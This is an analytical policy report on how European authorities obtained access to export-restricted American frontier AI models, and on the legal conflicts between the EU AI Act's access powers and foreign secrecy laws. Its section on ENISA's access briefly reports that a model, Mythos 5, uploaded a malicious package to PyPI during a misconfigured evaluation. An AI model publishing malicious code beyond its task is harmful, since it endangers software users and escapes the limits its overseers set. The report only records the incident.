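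Commission President Ursula von der Leyen raised the matter on 17 June at the G7 summit in Evian, with Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei present. She argued that Europe and the United States should be "strong partners in AI" because they use each other's technology and their financial systems are connected, as Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'* reported. French leaders called for faster support for Mistral. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch", according to Shakeel Sobhan in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

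### The power to do it again

Lutnick ended his letter of 30 June by reserving the right to reimpose a licence requirement "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. He set no criteria for doing so, and Spencer Fane notes that the letter does not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary process for showing new models to the government.

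Mayer Brown suggests a more predictable method, in which BIS could publish a temporary entry on the control list, in a category for newly controlled items, with technical thresholds that apply to every developer. Foreign regulators would then know in advance which models they might lose access to. They may not know now what Anthropic has agreed to, because the precise terms of its commitments on future releases are not public. A European agency that asks for early access to the next model therefore cannot tell whether Anthropic is free to grant it.

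## How did European authorities get access to the most restricted American models?

European authorities got access by negotiating with the companies. By 10 September 2026 ENISA was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and no European authority appears to have used a legal power to obtain either model. OpenAI volunteered its cyber models. Anthropic took nearly eight weeks to make an offer and more than three months to carry it out. The US government caused some of that delay, but it is hard to establish how much because most of the evidence about its role in the talks comes from anonymous sources.

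### April: talks without a test

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it gave the model to 12 large American technology companies and about 40 other organisations through Project Glasswing. Politico then spoke to officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe. Only Germany's, the BSI, confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic about the model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The BSI learned something about how Mythos worked but could not test it. ENISA would not say whether it was in contact with the company.

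The BSI had no legal power to demand more, and the Commission's powers would not begin until August. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the Act, told Politico that the EU had been sidelined because Anthropic had not released the model on the market.

Anthropic had signed the Code of Practice. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier argued that signatories must assess and reduce risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe", according to ICT Business' *Anthropic and EC Discuss AI Models*. This gave the Commission a reason to question Anthropic about Mythos, but no right to use the model.

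### May: OpenAI's offer and the trip to San Francisco

OpenAI began rolling out GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work, on 7 May (OpenAI, *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, 2026). Within days George Osborne, the former British chancellor who handles OpenAI's relations with governments, wrote to the European Commission to offer access, according to LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Newman and Figueiredo's *OpenAI plans to give EU access to latest ChatGPT model* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to offer the AI Office both the cyber model and the ordinary GPT-5.5. Governments and businesses could also apply, and OpenAI's engineers would give security briefings.

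The Commission's on-the-record statements show only that access was offered, although some reports from that week describe the AI Office as already having the model. According to The Decoder, Regnier said the Commission had not decided whether ENISA, the AI Office or other parts of its digital department would receive access. The Commission later confirmed access for ENISA.

Talks with Anthropic went more slowly. In *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, Schaefer (2026) reports that Regnier said the Commission had been trying for weeks to get access to Mythos, though he avoided a direct question about whether it had made a request. He also said the Commission would make sure it received access "if needed" once the AI Office's powers began in August. Thirty members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to Virkkunen calling for ENISA to get access,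 and finance ministers wanted access for their banks. A parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a hearing on 6 May, but the company declined, citing short notice.

Some people at the hearing were less worried about the delay. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told the committee that companies were already fixing their software with less advanced models, and that Mythos did not mean "doomsday" for security.

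At the end of May, Commission officials flew to San Francisco to ask for access in person. Regnier said Anthropic had by then given the Commission "extensive information" on the model's risks. The Commission still lacked access, and an anonymous source told Bloomberg that any decision on EU access would probably need the US government's approval, according to The Star's *EU girds for talks with Anthropic on access to Mythos AI model* (2026). Bloomberg also reported that White House officials had recently cited security concerns in rejecting Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to several dozen more organisations.

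Quartz (2026) cites a CNBC report that Anthropic required clearance from Washington before giving any foreign government access. A summary of CNBC's reporting by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC adds that the White House was worried about sharing Mythos with foreign governments in general, not with the EU in particular. That detail needs better confirmation.

If these accounts are right, the approval was informal, since no published export rule required a licence. Anthropic, already in a dispute with the Pentagon, still had good reason to defer to the White House.

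Anthropic may also have had its own reasons. Harry Law, a researcher at Cambridge, suggested to Schaefer that the company wanted only the best outside testers, with little risk of leaks and little bureaucracy, and that the AI Office was still "an unknown quantity". Both explanations could be true, and Anthropic did not have to say which mattered more.

### June: an offer on paper

Anthropic told the Commission over the weekend of 30 May that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). An ENISA spokesperson confirmed the offer to the *Financial Times* but said "the conditions are still being agreed" (Dubois and Murgia, *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos*, 2026). A day later Anthropic announced that it was adding 150 organisations in 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200,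 according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). The White House's objections in May were no longer preventing a much larger expansion.

The conditions covered security on both sides, and the EU had to show that it could protect ENISA's account from theft. Pisonero Hernández's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* cites an unnamed source who said the two sides still had to create a framework for "secure access". Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* likewise reported that the EU had to set up a mechanism with safeguards before access could begin. When a journalist asked about such safeguards in May, Regnier gave no specifics. Europe was therefore probably responsible for some of the delay.

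People familiar with the talks told Dubois and Murgia that the two sides had also not settled how much access Anthropic would gain to the EU's own systems. To use a model on Anthropic's servers to find flaws in European systems, ENISA has to send the model code or connect it to a network. Anthropic, which is subject to American courts, could then end up with a list of unrepaired weaknesses in those systems.

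The talks were still going on when the US order of 12 June cut off every foreign user. ENISA did not yet have access to the model, so it lost only the prospect of using it. The Commission said on 1 July that the invitation "has not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). Several outlets wrote that ENISA lost access on 12 June. PYMNTS's *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban* reported that Anthropic had given it access at the start of June, and Bertuzzi (2026), in *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models*, also described it as having restricted access, but the Commission's own statement is better evidence.

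While the order was in force, Virkkunen said publicly that she had raised the matter with Washington and Anthropic. In early July an EU delegation was in the United States to plan a regular dialogue on technology, which the two sides expected to cover frontier models, chips and cybersecurity, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

### July to September: the wait after the order

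The order explains less of ENISA's wait than the political reaction to it might suggest. ENISA confirmed the offer on 1 June, and the Commission confirmed 101 days later, on 10 September, that testing had begun. The order was in force for 18 of those days, and another 72 passed after Lutnick withdrew it.

Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026) attributes the delay to intense negotiation over how far ENISA could use the model. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*, drawing on Bloomberg, also describes months of wrangling over the nature and scope of the access. Anthropic declined to comment. In July, it had written that it was still coordinating with the US government on access for foreign partners, so Washington may also have contributed to the delay.

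Anthropic sent Donny Greenberg, a member of its technical staff, to appear before the Parliament on 14 July, although the committee had asked for its head of public policy. Greenberg said the company was working with the US government on a "sustainable framework" that would make access more predictable for customers and governments. According to White's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*, the Dutch member Kim van Sparrentak concluded that Anthropic "doesn't care about Europe".

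From 2 August the Commission had at least an arguable legal claim to access Mythos 5, because its broad definition of a single model could cover both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which had been on sale in Europe for a month. There is no sign that the Commission made this argument to Anthropic. It has not said whether political pressure or its new powers affected the outcome, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

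A Commission spokesperson told Newman that ENISA had meanwhile received OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber (*Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and ENISA received it within about a week. On 10 September, Regnier announced that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 and credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic" (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026).

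### What ENISA received

The Commission confirmed that ENISA's access excludes Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's newest version. An unnamed source told Bloomberg that AISI did not have 5.1 either, so Anthropic was probably not singling out the EU. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA uses, or whether filters block some of the agency's requests.

ENISA is allowed to use Mythos 5 only for defence, according to Techzine. It is unclear how strictly Anthropic interprets this. Anthropic could, for example, forbid writing working attacks, which security researchers often do to prove that a flaw is real. The parties also have not disclosed whether ENISA may publish its results or share them with national agencies such as the BSI, how long the access lasts, or what Anthropic records of the work. None of the reports mention access to the model's weights or internal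 states, so ENISA can probably use the model only through an account on Anthropic's servers.

ENISA does not enforce the AI Act's rules on models and got its access by agreement, so The Next Web was wrong to present the tests as one of the first examples of the system the Act was designed to create. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in July, distinguishes testing for cyber resilience from checking compliance with the Act. Cyber resilience testing is meant to find out whether a model suits a particular security task. The platform ENISA is building for these tests is not intended for compliance checks.

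If ENISA found that Mythos 5 could spot a serious flaw in hospital software within an hour, that would help the hospital. But the AI Office would need to know whether Anthropic had foreseen that a criminal might do the same, how well its safeguards would stop one, and what the company's unpublished tests had shown. The day before the Commission's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software, during a misconfigured evaluation. It is the AI Office's job to judge whether the company had managed that risk properly, and an account for defensive work would do little to help.

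ENISA's results also have less legal weight, because its tests do not count as the Article 92 evaluation required before any request for risk-reduction measures. An alarming result could still lead the AI Office to start its own inquiry, if the terms of access let ENISA share the result.

### Two companies, two approaches

OpenAI's offer in May was good for its business as well as for European security. Its main rival was refusing the same customers, and LaCasse describes competitors as positioning themselves as alternatives. OpenAI could also cite its work with EU and national cyber agencies in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published two days before the AI Office's powers began. It risked less by sharing than Anthropic did, because it had already released GPT-5.5, while Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release.

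The two companies' relations with Washington also differed, though The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems* notes that the US government restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for a time as well. It is unclear whether OpenAI sought clearance before it gave ENISA its models. The handover of GPT-6 Astra shows that a willing company could share a highly capable model with an EU body in days, at least when the US government did not block it.

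### Did voluntary access work?

The EU mostly got ENISA the access it needed without a lawsuit or a fine. By October ENISA had advanced models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). A formal demand might well have taken longer, and that option was not available for Mythos Preview in the spring. The main drawback was the delay. ENISA received Mythos 5 about five months after Anthropic announced the first Mythos model, when a newer version already existed.

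The stronger evidence that Europe is dependent is that Americans make the decisions about access. Anthropic chose the partners, the version and the permitted uses. The White House could apparently hold up an offer in May, and in June it stopped all foreign use in an afternoon. The Commission conceded much of this in the Action Plan, writing that "non-European decisions" increasingly govern access to such models. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the Parliament, thinks the deeper dependence is on the infrastructure that AI models need. If she is right, better terms with Anthropic would do little to reduce Europe's dependence.

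The two readings are compatible, but they support different expectations about the next model. The 2026 agreements are decent evidence that a cyber agency will get useful access as long as it shares the company's interests and the US government does not object. They are much weaker evidence that a regulator would get the same access, because ENISA asked for help with defence and had no power to impose penalties for what it found.

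The Commission's later plans deal with only part of the problem. It promised a "Blueprint" by the end of 2026, with criteria for which European organisations should get access to powerful cyber models and how they should protect that access. The Blueprint will place no new obligations on developers. ENISA and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, are also due to finish their testing platform by the end of the year, which will let energy companies, banks and hospitals try AI tools on mock networks. Participants must bring their own access keys, so a grid operator that Anthropic has turned down will not be able to test Mythos there.

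The Blueprint should also contain contingency measures in case a company or a foreign government withdraws a model again. The Commission has not specified these measures, except to say that it will explore buying access jointly with member states. A joint contract might get better terms, but it would not have kept Mythos 5 running in June. ENISA has begun testing a couple of Chinese open-weight models, which it can keep using whatever the US government decides.

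## Can a developer refuse because its own government forbids disclosure?

EU law probably gives a developer no right to refuse. The AI Act contains no exception for companies whose own governments forbid them to give access. In the closest case so far, the EU's General Court declined to protect a Chinese maker of security scanners. However, that company offered almost no proof that its home state's law prevented it from complying, and no EU court has yet ruled on a company that had such proof. A developer that had it would probably obey its own government and argue with the Commission about the size of the fine.

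### When the two laws collide

ENISA received models by agreement, so a developer that later faced an American ban could have stopped providing them. An access decision under Article 92, however, is binding. If the developer's home state forbids that access, the company has to break one of the two laws or leave the European market.

The European Commission can fine only the company, but under the US Export Control Reform Act a person who wilfully breaks an export restriction can go to prison for up to 20 years. Managers who have to choose between a fine and a criminal charge at home will nearly always risk the fine.

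A true conflict is rarer than it may seem. The June 2026 order required Anthropic to get a licence, so European access would have been impossible only if the Commerce Department had refused one or had not answered before the Commission's deadline. A White House request to wait is not legally binding. Anthropic's commitments of 30 June are a less clear case, because the company made them voluntarily but could face new controls if it broke them.

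### National security in the AI Act

Neither Article 92 nor the Implementing Regulation has an exception or a procedure for conflicting foreign law. Article 2(3) excludes some national security matters from the Act's scope, but this exclusion helps a foreign state very little.

The paragraph preserves the member states' competences over national security. France could rely on this if the Act interfered with the work of its intelligence services, but the United States and China are not member states. Even member states cannot use the argument freely. A post on Verfassungsblog, a website on constitutional law, describes a long history of member states claiming such matters for themselves and the EU's Court of Justice attaching conditions.

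The paragraph also excludes AI systems placed on the market or used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. Recital 24 of the EU AI Act justifies this partly by the defence policies of the EU and its members, but the rule is not limited to European armed forces, so an American military system could qualify. A commercial model does not qualify merely because a government regards it as a security asset. Ordinary customers used Fable 5 to write software, so its use was not exclusively military.

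Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, national security interests and "information classified pursuant to Union or national law". In EU legislation, "national law" normally means the law of a member state, so a document that only the US government has classified may not get this last protection. In any case, these rules govern how the Commission treats information it has received and do not entitle a developer to withhold it.

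Article 78 also limits authorities to data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and exercising their powers. A developer could argue that access forbidden by its home state is not strictly necessary if the Commission can answer the same question in a lawful way. This is probably the developer's best argument under the Act itself, but it would fail where no adequate substitute exists.

The Act has special rules for some European secrets. When a police, immigration or asylum authority develops certain high-risk AI systems itself, the technical documentation stays on its premises, and only inspectors with the right security clearance may see it. The Act has no similar rules for an American developer with classified files.

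### What the Code of Practice lets a company black out

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) contains the one explicit concession to foreign security law. Companies that sign the Code must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time they release a model. In the report, the company explains why it considers the model's risks acceptable and provides test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Measure 7.7 requires the company to send the report without redactions, unless these are "required by national security laws to which Signatories are subject".

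That wording covers an American company bound by American secrecy rules, because it is not limited to European law. It probably also covers export controls, which exist partly to protect national security. But the law must require the redaction, so a company could not rely on Measure 7.7 merely because an official had asked it to keep quiet or because it feared for its trade secrets.

The exception does not extend to the Code's other documents:

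| Document | Redactions the Code allows |
|---|---|
| Safety and Security Framework (the company's general plan for managing risk) | None |
| Model Report | Those that national security laws require |
| Reports of serious incidents | Those that other EU laws require |

The Code's rule on reporting incidents could conflict with American secrecy law. Suppose an AI agent broke into an American weapons contractor and the US government classified the details. The Code gives a developer five days to make an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach, including the chain of events, and American secrecy law is not among the permitted reasons for leaving something out. The drafters may not have thought of such a case.

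The exception in Measure 7.7 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* also concerns a document, and the Code has no equivalent exception for access to the model. The Commission approved the Code in August 2025, so a developer could fairly point out that it has already accepted some limits set by foreign security law. This might persuade the Commission to be lenient, but the Code cannot override a binding decision under the Act.

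### How courts treat foreign prohibitions

American courts have long ordered foreign companies to produce evidence that their own governments forbid them to disclose. In the leading case, *Aérospatiale* (1987), people injured in a plane crash in Iowa sued two manufacturers owned by the French state. The manufacturers replied that a French "blocking statute" made it a crime to hand evidence to foreign courts. The US Supreme Court held that American courts can order companies to produce evidence despite such a statute.

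Under *Aérospatiale*, a judge should still weigh how important the evidence is, how specific the request is, where the information originated, whether there is another way to get it, and what interests each country has at stake. The Court gave little weight to the French statute's blanket ban on disclosure. It considered such a statute relevant only to the extent that the statute shows a government's interest in keeping specific kinds of material secret. By that standard, an American order about one named model with unusual hacking abilities would deserve more weight than the French statute did.

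In an earlier American case, *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), a Swiss company was suing to recover property that the US government had seized during the Second World War, but Swiss authorities had forbidden it to produce bank records. The Supreme Court upheld the order to produce the records, but held that the lower court should not have dismissed the company's whole claim, because the company had tried in good faith to comply.

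The EU itself limits foreign demands for data. Under Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation, a foreign court's or authority's demand for personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a legal assistance treaty, although a company may sometimes transfer the data on other grounds. The US government could reasonably ask why the EU expects better treatment for its own demands. That is a good diplomatic argument for a treaty on model inspections, but it gives a company no defence in an EU court.

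EU competition law contains the nearest thing to such a defence. In *Ladbroke* (1997), the Court of Justice held that the competition rules apply only to what companies do on their own initiative, so a company is not liable if national legislation requires the anti-competitive conduct or leaves no room for competition. The courts read this narrowly, and a company remains liable if the state merely encouraged the conduct or made it easier.

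### The Nuctech ruling

The most useful precedent is the EU General Court's 2024 interim ruling in *Nuctech Warsaw Company Limited and Nuctech Netherlands v Commission*, a case about subsidies. In April 2024, Commission officials inspected the Polish and Dutch offices of Nuctech, a Chinese company that makes security scanners, and asked for several employees' mailboxes. The subsidiaries replied that the emails were on their parent company's servers in China. They argued that handing over the emails could violate Chinese law, with prison sentences of up to seven years if the emails contained state secrets.

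The court's president refused to suspend the Commission's demands. He held that their validity depends on EU law, not Chinese law, and that companies choosing to do business in the EU "cannot, in principle," rely on another state's rules to avoid EU law. Otherwise, he reasoned, they could escape investigations by storing their data abroad and would have an advantage over European competitors.

Much of the ruling concerned Nuctech's lack of evidence. The company had not shown that any mailbox contained state secrets, that it had asked the Chinese authorities for permission, or that they had refused. It also had not suggested another way to provide the information without breaking Chinese law. The president described its argument about Chinese law as "extremely laconic". Nuctech failed this part of the test for interim relief even though it normally requires only an argument that is not obviously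 unfounded.

The Court of Justice dismissed an appeal in March 2025. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Scanning for Foreign Subsidies*, it did so only because Nuctech had not shown urgency, without examining the other grounds. The General Court heard the main case on 14 April 2026, according to *EU Foreign Subsidies Regulation (FSR)* (2026) by VBB, the law firm that represents Nuctech. The court appears not to have given judgment yet.

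On 15 May 2026, China's Ministry of Justice designated the Commission's cross-border demands "unjustified extraterritorial jurisdiction measures" and prohibited organisations and individuals from carrying them out or helping to. *China Designates EC FSR Measures during EC Investigation of Nuctech as "Unjustified"* (Laprévote, Kaniecki and colleagues, 2026) lists fines, trade restrictions and bans on entering or leaving China among the possible penalties. Nuctech can now cite a formal prohibition that did not exist in 2024.

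A government's ban on disclosure may not help a developer much in the EU's courts. Conflict of Laws' *China’s Countering Improper Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulation Blocked EU’s Extraterritorial Data Acquisition* argues that an EU court is unlikely to accept a Chinese blocking notice as a defence. If foreign governments could stop EU investigations by issuing such notices, they would have a strong incentive to do so.

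### Would the same reasoning apply to an AI model?

No court has applied any of these cases to the AI Act, so any answer is a prediction. In *EU Court Upholds Commission’s Power To Demand Data Held by Foreign Companies*, Batchelor, Junck and colleagues (2024) expected the Nuctech ruling to affect other areas of EU enforcement.

EU law would almost certainly still determine whether a Commission decision is valid. Entering the EU market would almost certainly still count as accepting EU rules, since the AI Act expressly covers providers from outside the EU. A court would probably also expect the developer to prove that the foreign law covers the requested access, apply for permission, and offer alternatives. The law firm A&O Shearman's *EU Foreign Subsidy Regulation* similarly concludes from Nuctech that companies may need to seek exemptions at home or risk sanctions under both laws.

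In June, Anthropic would have had a much better case than Nuctech did, because it had a letter that named its models and threatened criminal penalties. If it had also applied for a licence and been refused, it could have supplied nearly all the proof that Nuctech lacked. The president of the EU General Court left open whether the risks under foreign law might "exceptionally" have to be weighed against the need to enforce EU law. A developer facing prosecution might therefore persuade a judge to suspend an access decision until the court ruled.

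The facts also favour the developer more than they favoured Nuctech. Nuctech's employees used their mailboxes for daily work in the EU, and the president relied on this. An American company trains its model and keeps the weights in the United States, and Europeans receive only the outputs. The Commission could answer that the outputs come from those weights, and that it cannot judge the product's risks without examining the weights. This answer is fairly convincing for a model on sale in Europe, but much less so for a version that only American partners use.

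*Ladbroke* would probably help a developer less than it first appears. The case concerned a member state's legislation, and if a member state forces companies to break the competition rules, the Commission can take that state to court. It has no such remedy against the United States. The AI Act also has no rule that limits its duties to what companies do on their own initiative. A developer could try to contest a fine by arguing that it did not refuse on its own initiative, because the Commission has to find that it acted intentionally or negligently. But a company that knowingly refuses access acts intentionally, even if it has a good reason.

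The foreign prohibition would probably matter most when the Commission sets the penalty. A company that applied for a licence and offered substitutes has committed a less serious offence than one that ignored the request. The result could resemble *Rogers*, with a valid order and a lighter penalty for a company that tried to obey it.

Inspectors who want to visit the developer's servers outside the EU also generally need the consent of the country where the servers are, because international law generally forbids officials to exercise their powers in another state without it. Wolters Kluwer notes that in subsidy cases the Commission can inspect premises outside the EU only with the cooperation of the country concerned. The AI Act lets the Commission request access to hosting infrastructure and does not specify where the servers must be. But if the developer agreed to a visit in California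 and the US government objected, a Commission decision would not be enough for the inspection to go ahead.

The AI Act also doesn't let the Commission decide against an uncooperative company on the facts available, as it can in subsidy cases. But a request to restrict or withdraw the model would at least avoid the conflict of laws, because no American law requires a developer to sell a model in Europe.

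### Classified results and classified models

Classified material is harder for a foreign regulator to obtain than export-controlled material, because the company may have no power to disclose it to anyone abroad. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in 2024, and Anthropic did not publish the results. The agency can judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a bomb, but its reasons may be secret.

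American law treats nuclear and biological test results differently. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private company produced it. A test transcript in which a model worked out such a design could be secret even if no official had ever seen it. On most other subjects, the government can classify only information that it owns or controls, or that someone produced for it. That usually excludes the results of a company's own biology tests, but the government may be able to classify results from tests the company ran with a government laboratory.

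Measure 7.7 lets a company black out classified results in its Model Report. The company may not have those results, since a laboratory can tell it which topics to block without explaining why. But the AI Office need not accept a secret test as proof that a risk is under control. If the company cannot show the evidence, it could run a second test with unclassified questions, for example on published nuclear physics, and submit those results. Such a test would show less about the worst cases.

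The American government could share the original results itself. The EU and the United States have had an agreement on protecting each other's classified information since 2007, and it covers the Commission. The agreement does not oblige either side to release anything. Nuclear weapons data is subject to stricter rules, so the American government probably could not share results containing it this way.

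In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models built for classified work at American national security agencies. If such a model shares a training run with a commercial one, the Commission could again argue that the two count as a single model. Article 2(3) could help the developer here, because it excludes AI systems used exclusively for national security from the AI Act. It also excludes systems that are not on the EU market but whose output people in the EU use only for such purposes, such as an intelligence tool whose reports American officers read at Ramstein air base in Germany.

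The exclusion covers AI systems, meaning products built around a model, but does not mention the models themselves. Although no court has considered the question, the AI Office could probably inspect the commercial version of a model but not the classified one.

### What a company could still disclose

Suppose an American developer sells a model in Europe. The US government has sent it a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national can use a version without safeguards, examine the model's internal states or receive its weights. The letter does not restrict the public version or documents. The European Commission then adopts an access decision with a 30-day deadline and requests the company's test results.

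The company should apply for a licence at once, show the Commission the letter if it is free to do so, and ask for more time before the deadline passes. It could meanwhile offer the following:

| The Commission wants | American restriction | What the company could provide |
|---|---|---|
| A version without safeguards | Licence required | The public version, and results of the company's own tests without safeguards |
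| Access to internal states | Licence required | Results of experiments that the Commission designs and American staff carry out |
| Nuclear tests by a government laboratory | Classified | The fact and date of the tests, if these are not secret, and results of an unclassified substitute |
| The company's own biology tests | None for most of the content | The full report, without any laboratory methods that export law controls |

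This offer's weakness is that the company's employees would run the most important experiments, so the Commission would have to trust them. The Commission could reduce this problem by choosing the questions itself and demanding a large random sample of the transcripts. The Code already commits signatories to provide more samples from their own tests if the AI Office asks.

The Commission could also appoint an American citizen as its independent expert, since the Implementing Regulation sets no nationality requirement. The licence requirement in this example applies to foreign nationals, so an American expert might be able to test the model in California without a licence and send only conclusions to Brussels. The company would be wise to ask BIS first, because the expert would be working for a foreign authority, and a detailed report could itself export controlled technology.

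## Can regulatory review become a channel for technology transfer or theft?

It can, but the danger depends on what the regulator receives. Theft of the model's weights could do severe damage, and an outside expert who has read a company's training code can take its ideas to a competitor. Answers from an API reveal much less. A developer may cite these risks when it refuses access that its own government allows, and a home government may cite them to justify banning access.

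### Four ways for technology to leak

Regulatory officials could deliberately pass what they obtain to domestic companies. They would need material that a competitor can use, such as weights, training code or records of how the developer selected its data. Public API access is nearly useless for this, though it can help with distillation, in which a company trains its own model on a better model's answers. A regulator's account with no volume limit could supply those answers in bulk.

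Outside experts can leak technology without taking any files. A professor who spends a month reading a developer's training code and then joins a competitor will remember which methods worked and which failed. An expert who has only queried the model through an API will have learned mainly how to test models.

Regulators can also spread know-how by accident. An official might read in one company's documents that a certain filter removes dangerous biology from training data, then reveal that method by asking another company why it has no such filter. The public may benefit when a safety technique spreads this way, but techniques that only make models more capable can leak too. These leaks can happen only if regulators have access to code, data or internal documents.

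Intruders can steal whatever the regulator stores. If the regulator uses an API, they can steal its login and transcripts. The login is much more useful to them if it opens a version of the model without safeguards or lets inspectors work with the weights on the developer's machines. If the regulator holds its own copy of the weights, intruders can steal them from the regulator as well as from the developer.

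### The American case against China

The fear of forced technology transfer comes largely from foreign companies' experience in China. After an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act, the US Trade Representative (USTR) concluded in a March 2018 report that China used two main tools to require or pressure American companies to transfer technology. The first was ownership rules that made foreign companies in some industries form joint ventures, whose Chinese partners could then ask for technology. The second was licensing and administrative review, in which officials had wide discretion and could press applicants to transfer technology.

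The findings on licensing are closer to what an AI developer might face. Companies complained that officials demanded more technical detail than approval seemed to require and showed it to expert panels, whose members could have ties to Chinese competitors. The report also cited a 2017 survey by the US-China Business Council, in which 19% of responding companies said they had been asked to transfer technology to China in the past year. A third of those said the request came from a central government body.

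USTR repeated the charge that November. According to FreightWaves' *USTR*, the agency's update drew on a press article about Chinese tactics, which included filling regulatory panels with experts who might pass secrets to competitors. This tactic created an opportunity for leaks, but the account does not establish how often they happened. Many companies would speak only anonymously because they feared retaliation, and officials tended to make their demands orally. The American evidence is therefore fairly good on pressure from officials but weaker on how much technology the review panels gave away.

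The Chinese government's *China's White Paper on Trade* (2018) denied that China had ever forced foreign companies to transfer technology. It described the transfers as voluntary contracts through which multinationals kept earning money from older technology, and it called American companies the largest beneficiaries. China IP News' *US Accusing China of IP Theft, Forced Technology Transfer Utterly Unfounded* reported that a June 2019 white paper called the accusation "utterly unfounded". The Chinese argument has some force where a company sold a licence at a price it liked. It is weaker where a company needs a permit to sell its product, because the company cannot bargain freely with the official who issues the permit.

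China nevertheless amended its Administrative Licensing Law in 2019 to stop officials from making technology transfer a condition of a licence. Its Foreign Investment Law, in force since January 2020, forbids officials to force transfers by administrative means. In the "Phase One" trade agreement of January 2020, China promised the United States that reviewers would request no more confidential information than they needed. It also promised to keep that information from outside experts who compete with the company or have a financial interest in the result.

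In an April 2025 white paper, China again stated that it prohibits forced technology transfer, according to the National Law Review's *China's State Council Releases White Paper* (2025). The US government was not convinced, and that October USTR's *Initiation of Section 301 Investigation* (2025) opened an inquiry into whether China had kept its Phase One commitments. Outsiders will find it hard to check whether officials follow the ban, because any pressure they apply in conversation would leave little trace.

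### Trade agreements that protect source code

Several trade agreements forbid governments from demanding source code from each other's companies. Article 19.16 of the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), which appears in the International Trade Administration's *Digital Trade* (2023), bars each country from requiring access to source code as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using software. The ban also covers any algorithm "expressed in that source code".

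Under an exception in the article, regulators and courts may require a company to hand over code for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case, provided they guard against unauthorised disclosure. The company keeps any trade secret claim it had.

The American consumer group Public Citizen considers this exception too narrow. Its *Comment to USTR on USMCA Review* (2025) argues that a regulator may need the code to find out whether it has grounds for an investigation, and that the rule restricts independent audits. The group also says the rule lets regulators act only after documented harm. That seems to go further than the text, which allows inspections and examinations without requiring prior harm. The group's objection is stronger for a routine review of every new model, which might not count as a "specific" inspection.

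Software companies want to keep the ban. In its *Comments on the Operation of the USMCA*, the Business Software Alliance (BSA), which also objected to the European Commission's access powers, calls the agreement's digital rules a cornerstone of American economic and national security strategy. The three countries are now reviewing the agreement, but the digital rules had not changed by 18 October, according to ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* (2026).

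The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), whose members include Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom, has a narrower ban. Its Article 14.17, quoted in the Open Rights Group's *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership*, covers only mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure. A hacking model released to a few dozen selected partners would probably not count as mass-market. The article lets governments require changes to code so that software complies with their laws, but it has no express exception for regulators who want to read the code.

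The EU's trade agreement with the United Kingdom goes further in one respect, because Article 207 bans demands for source code even when they are not a condition for selling anything. Courts and competition authorities are exempt. So are regulators acting under laws on "the protection of public safety with regard to users online", again with safeguards against disclosure. If the AI Office wanted training code from a British-owned developer, this last exception would fit an inquiry into whether a chatbot harms its users. It would fit less well if the concern were an attack on a power station, since the victims might never have used the model. The Office could then try to rely on the agreement's general exceptions.

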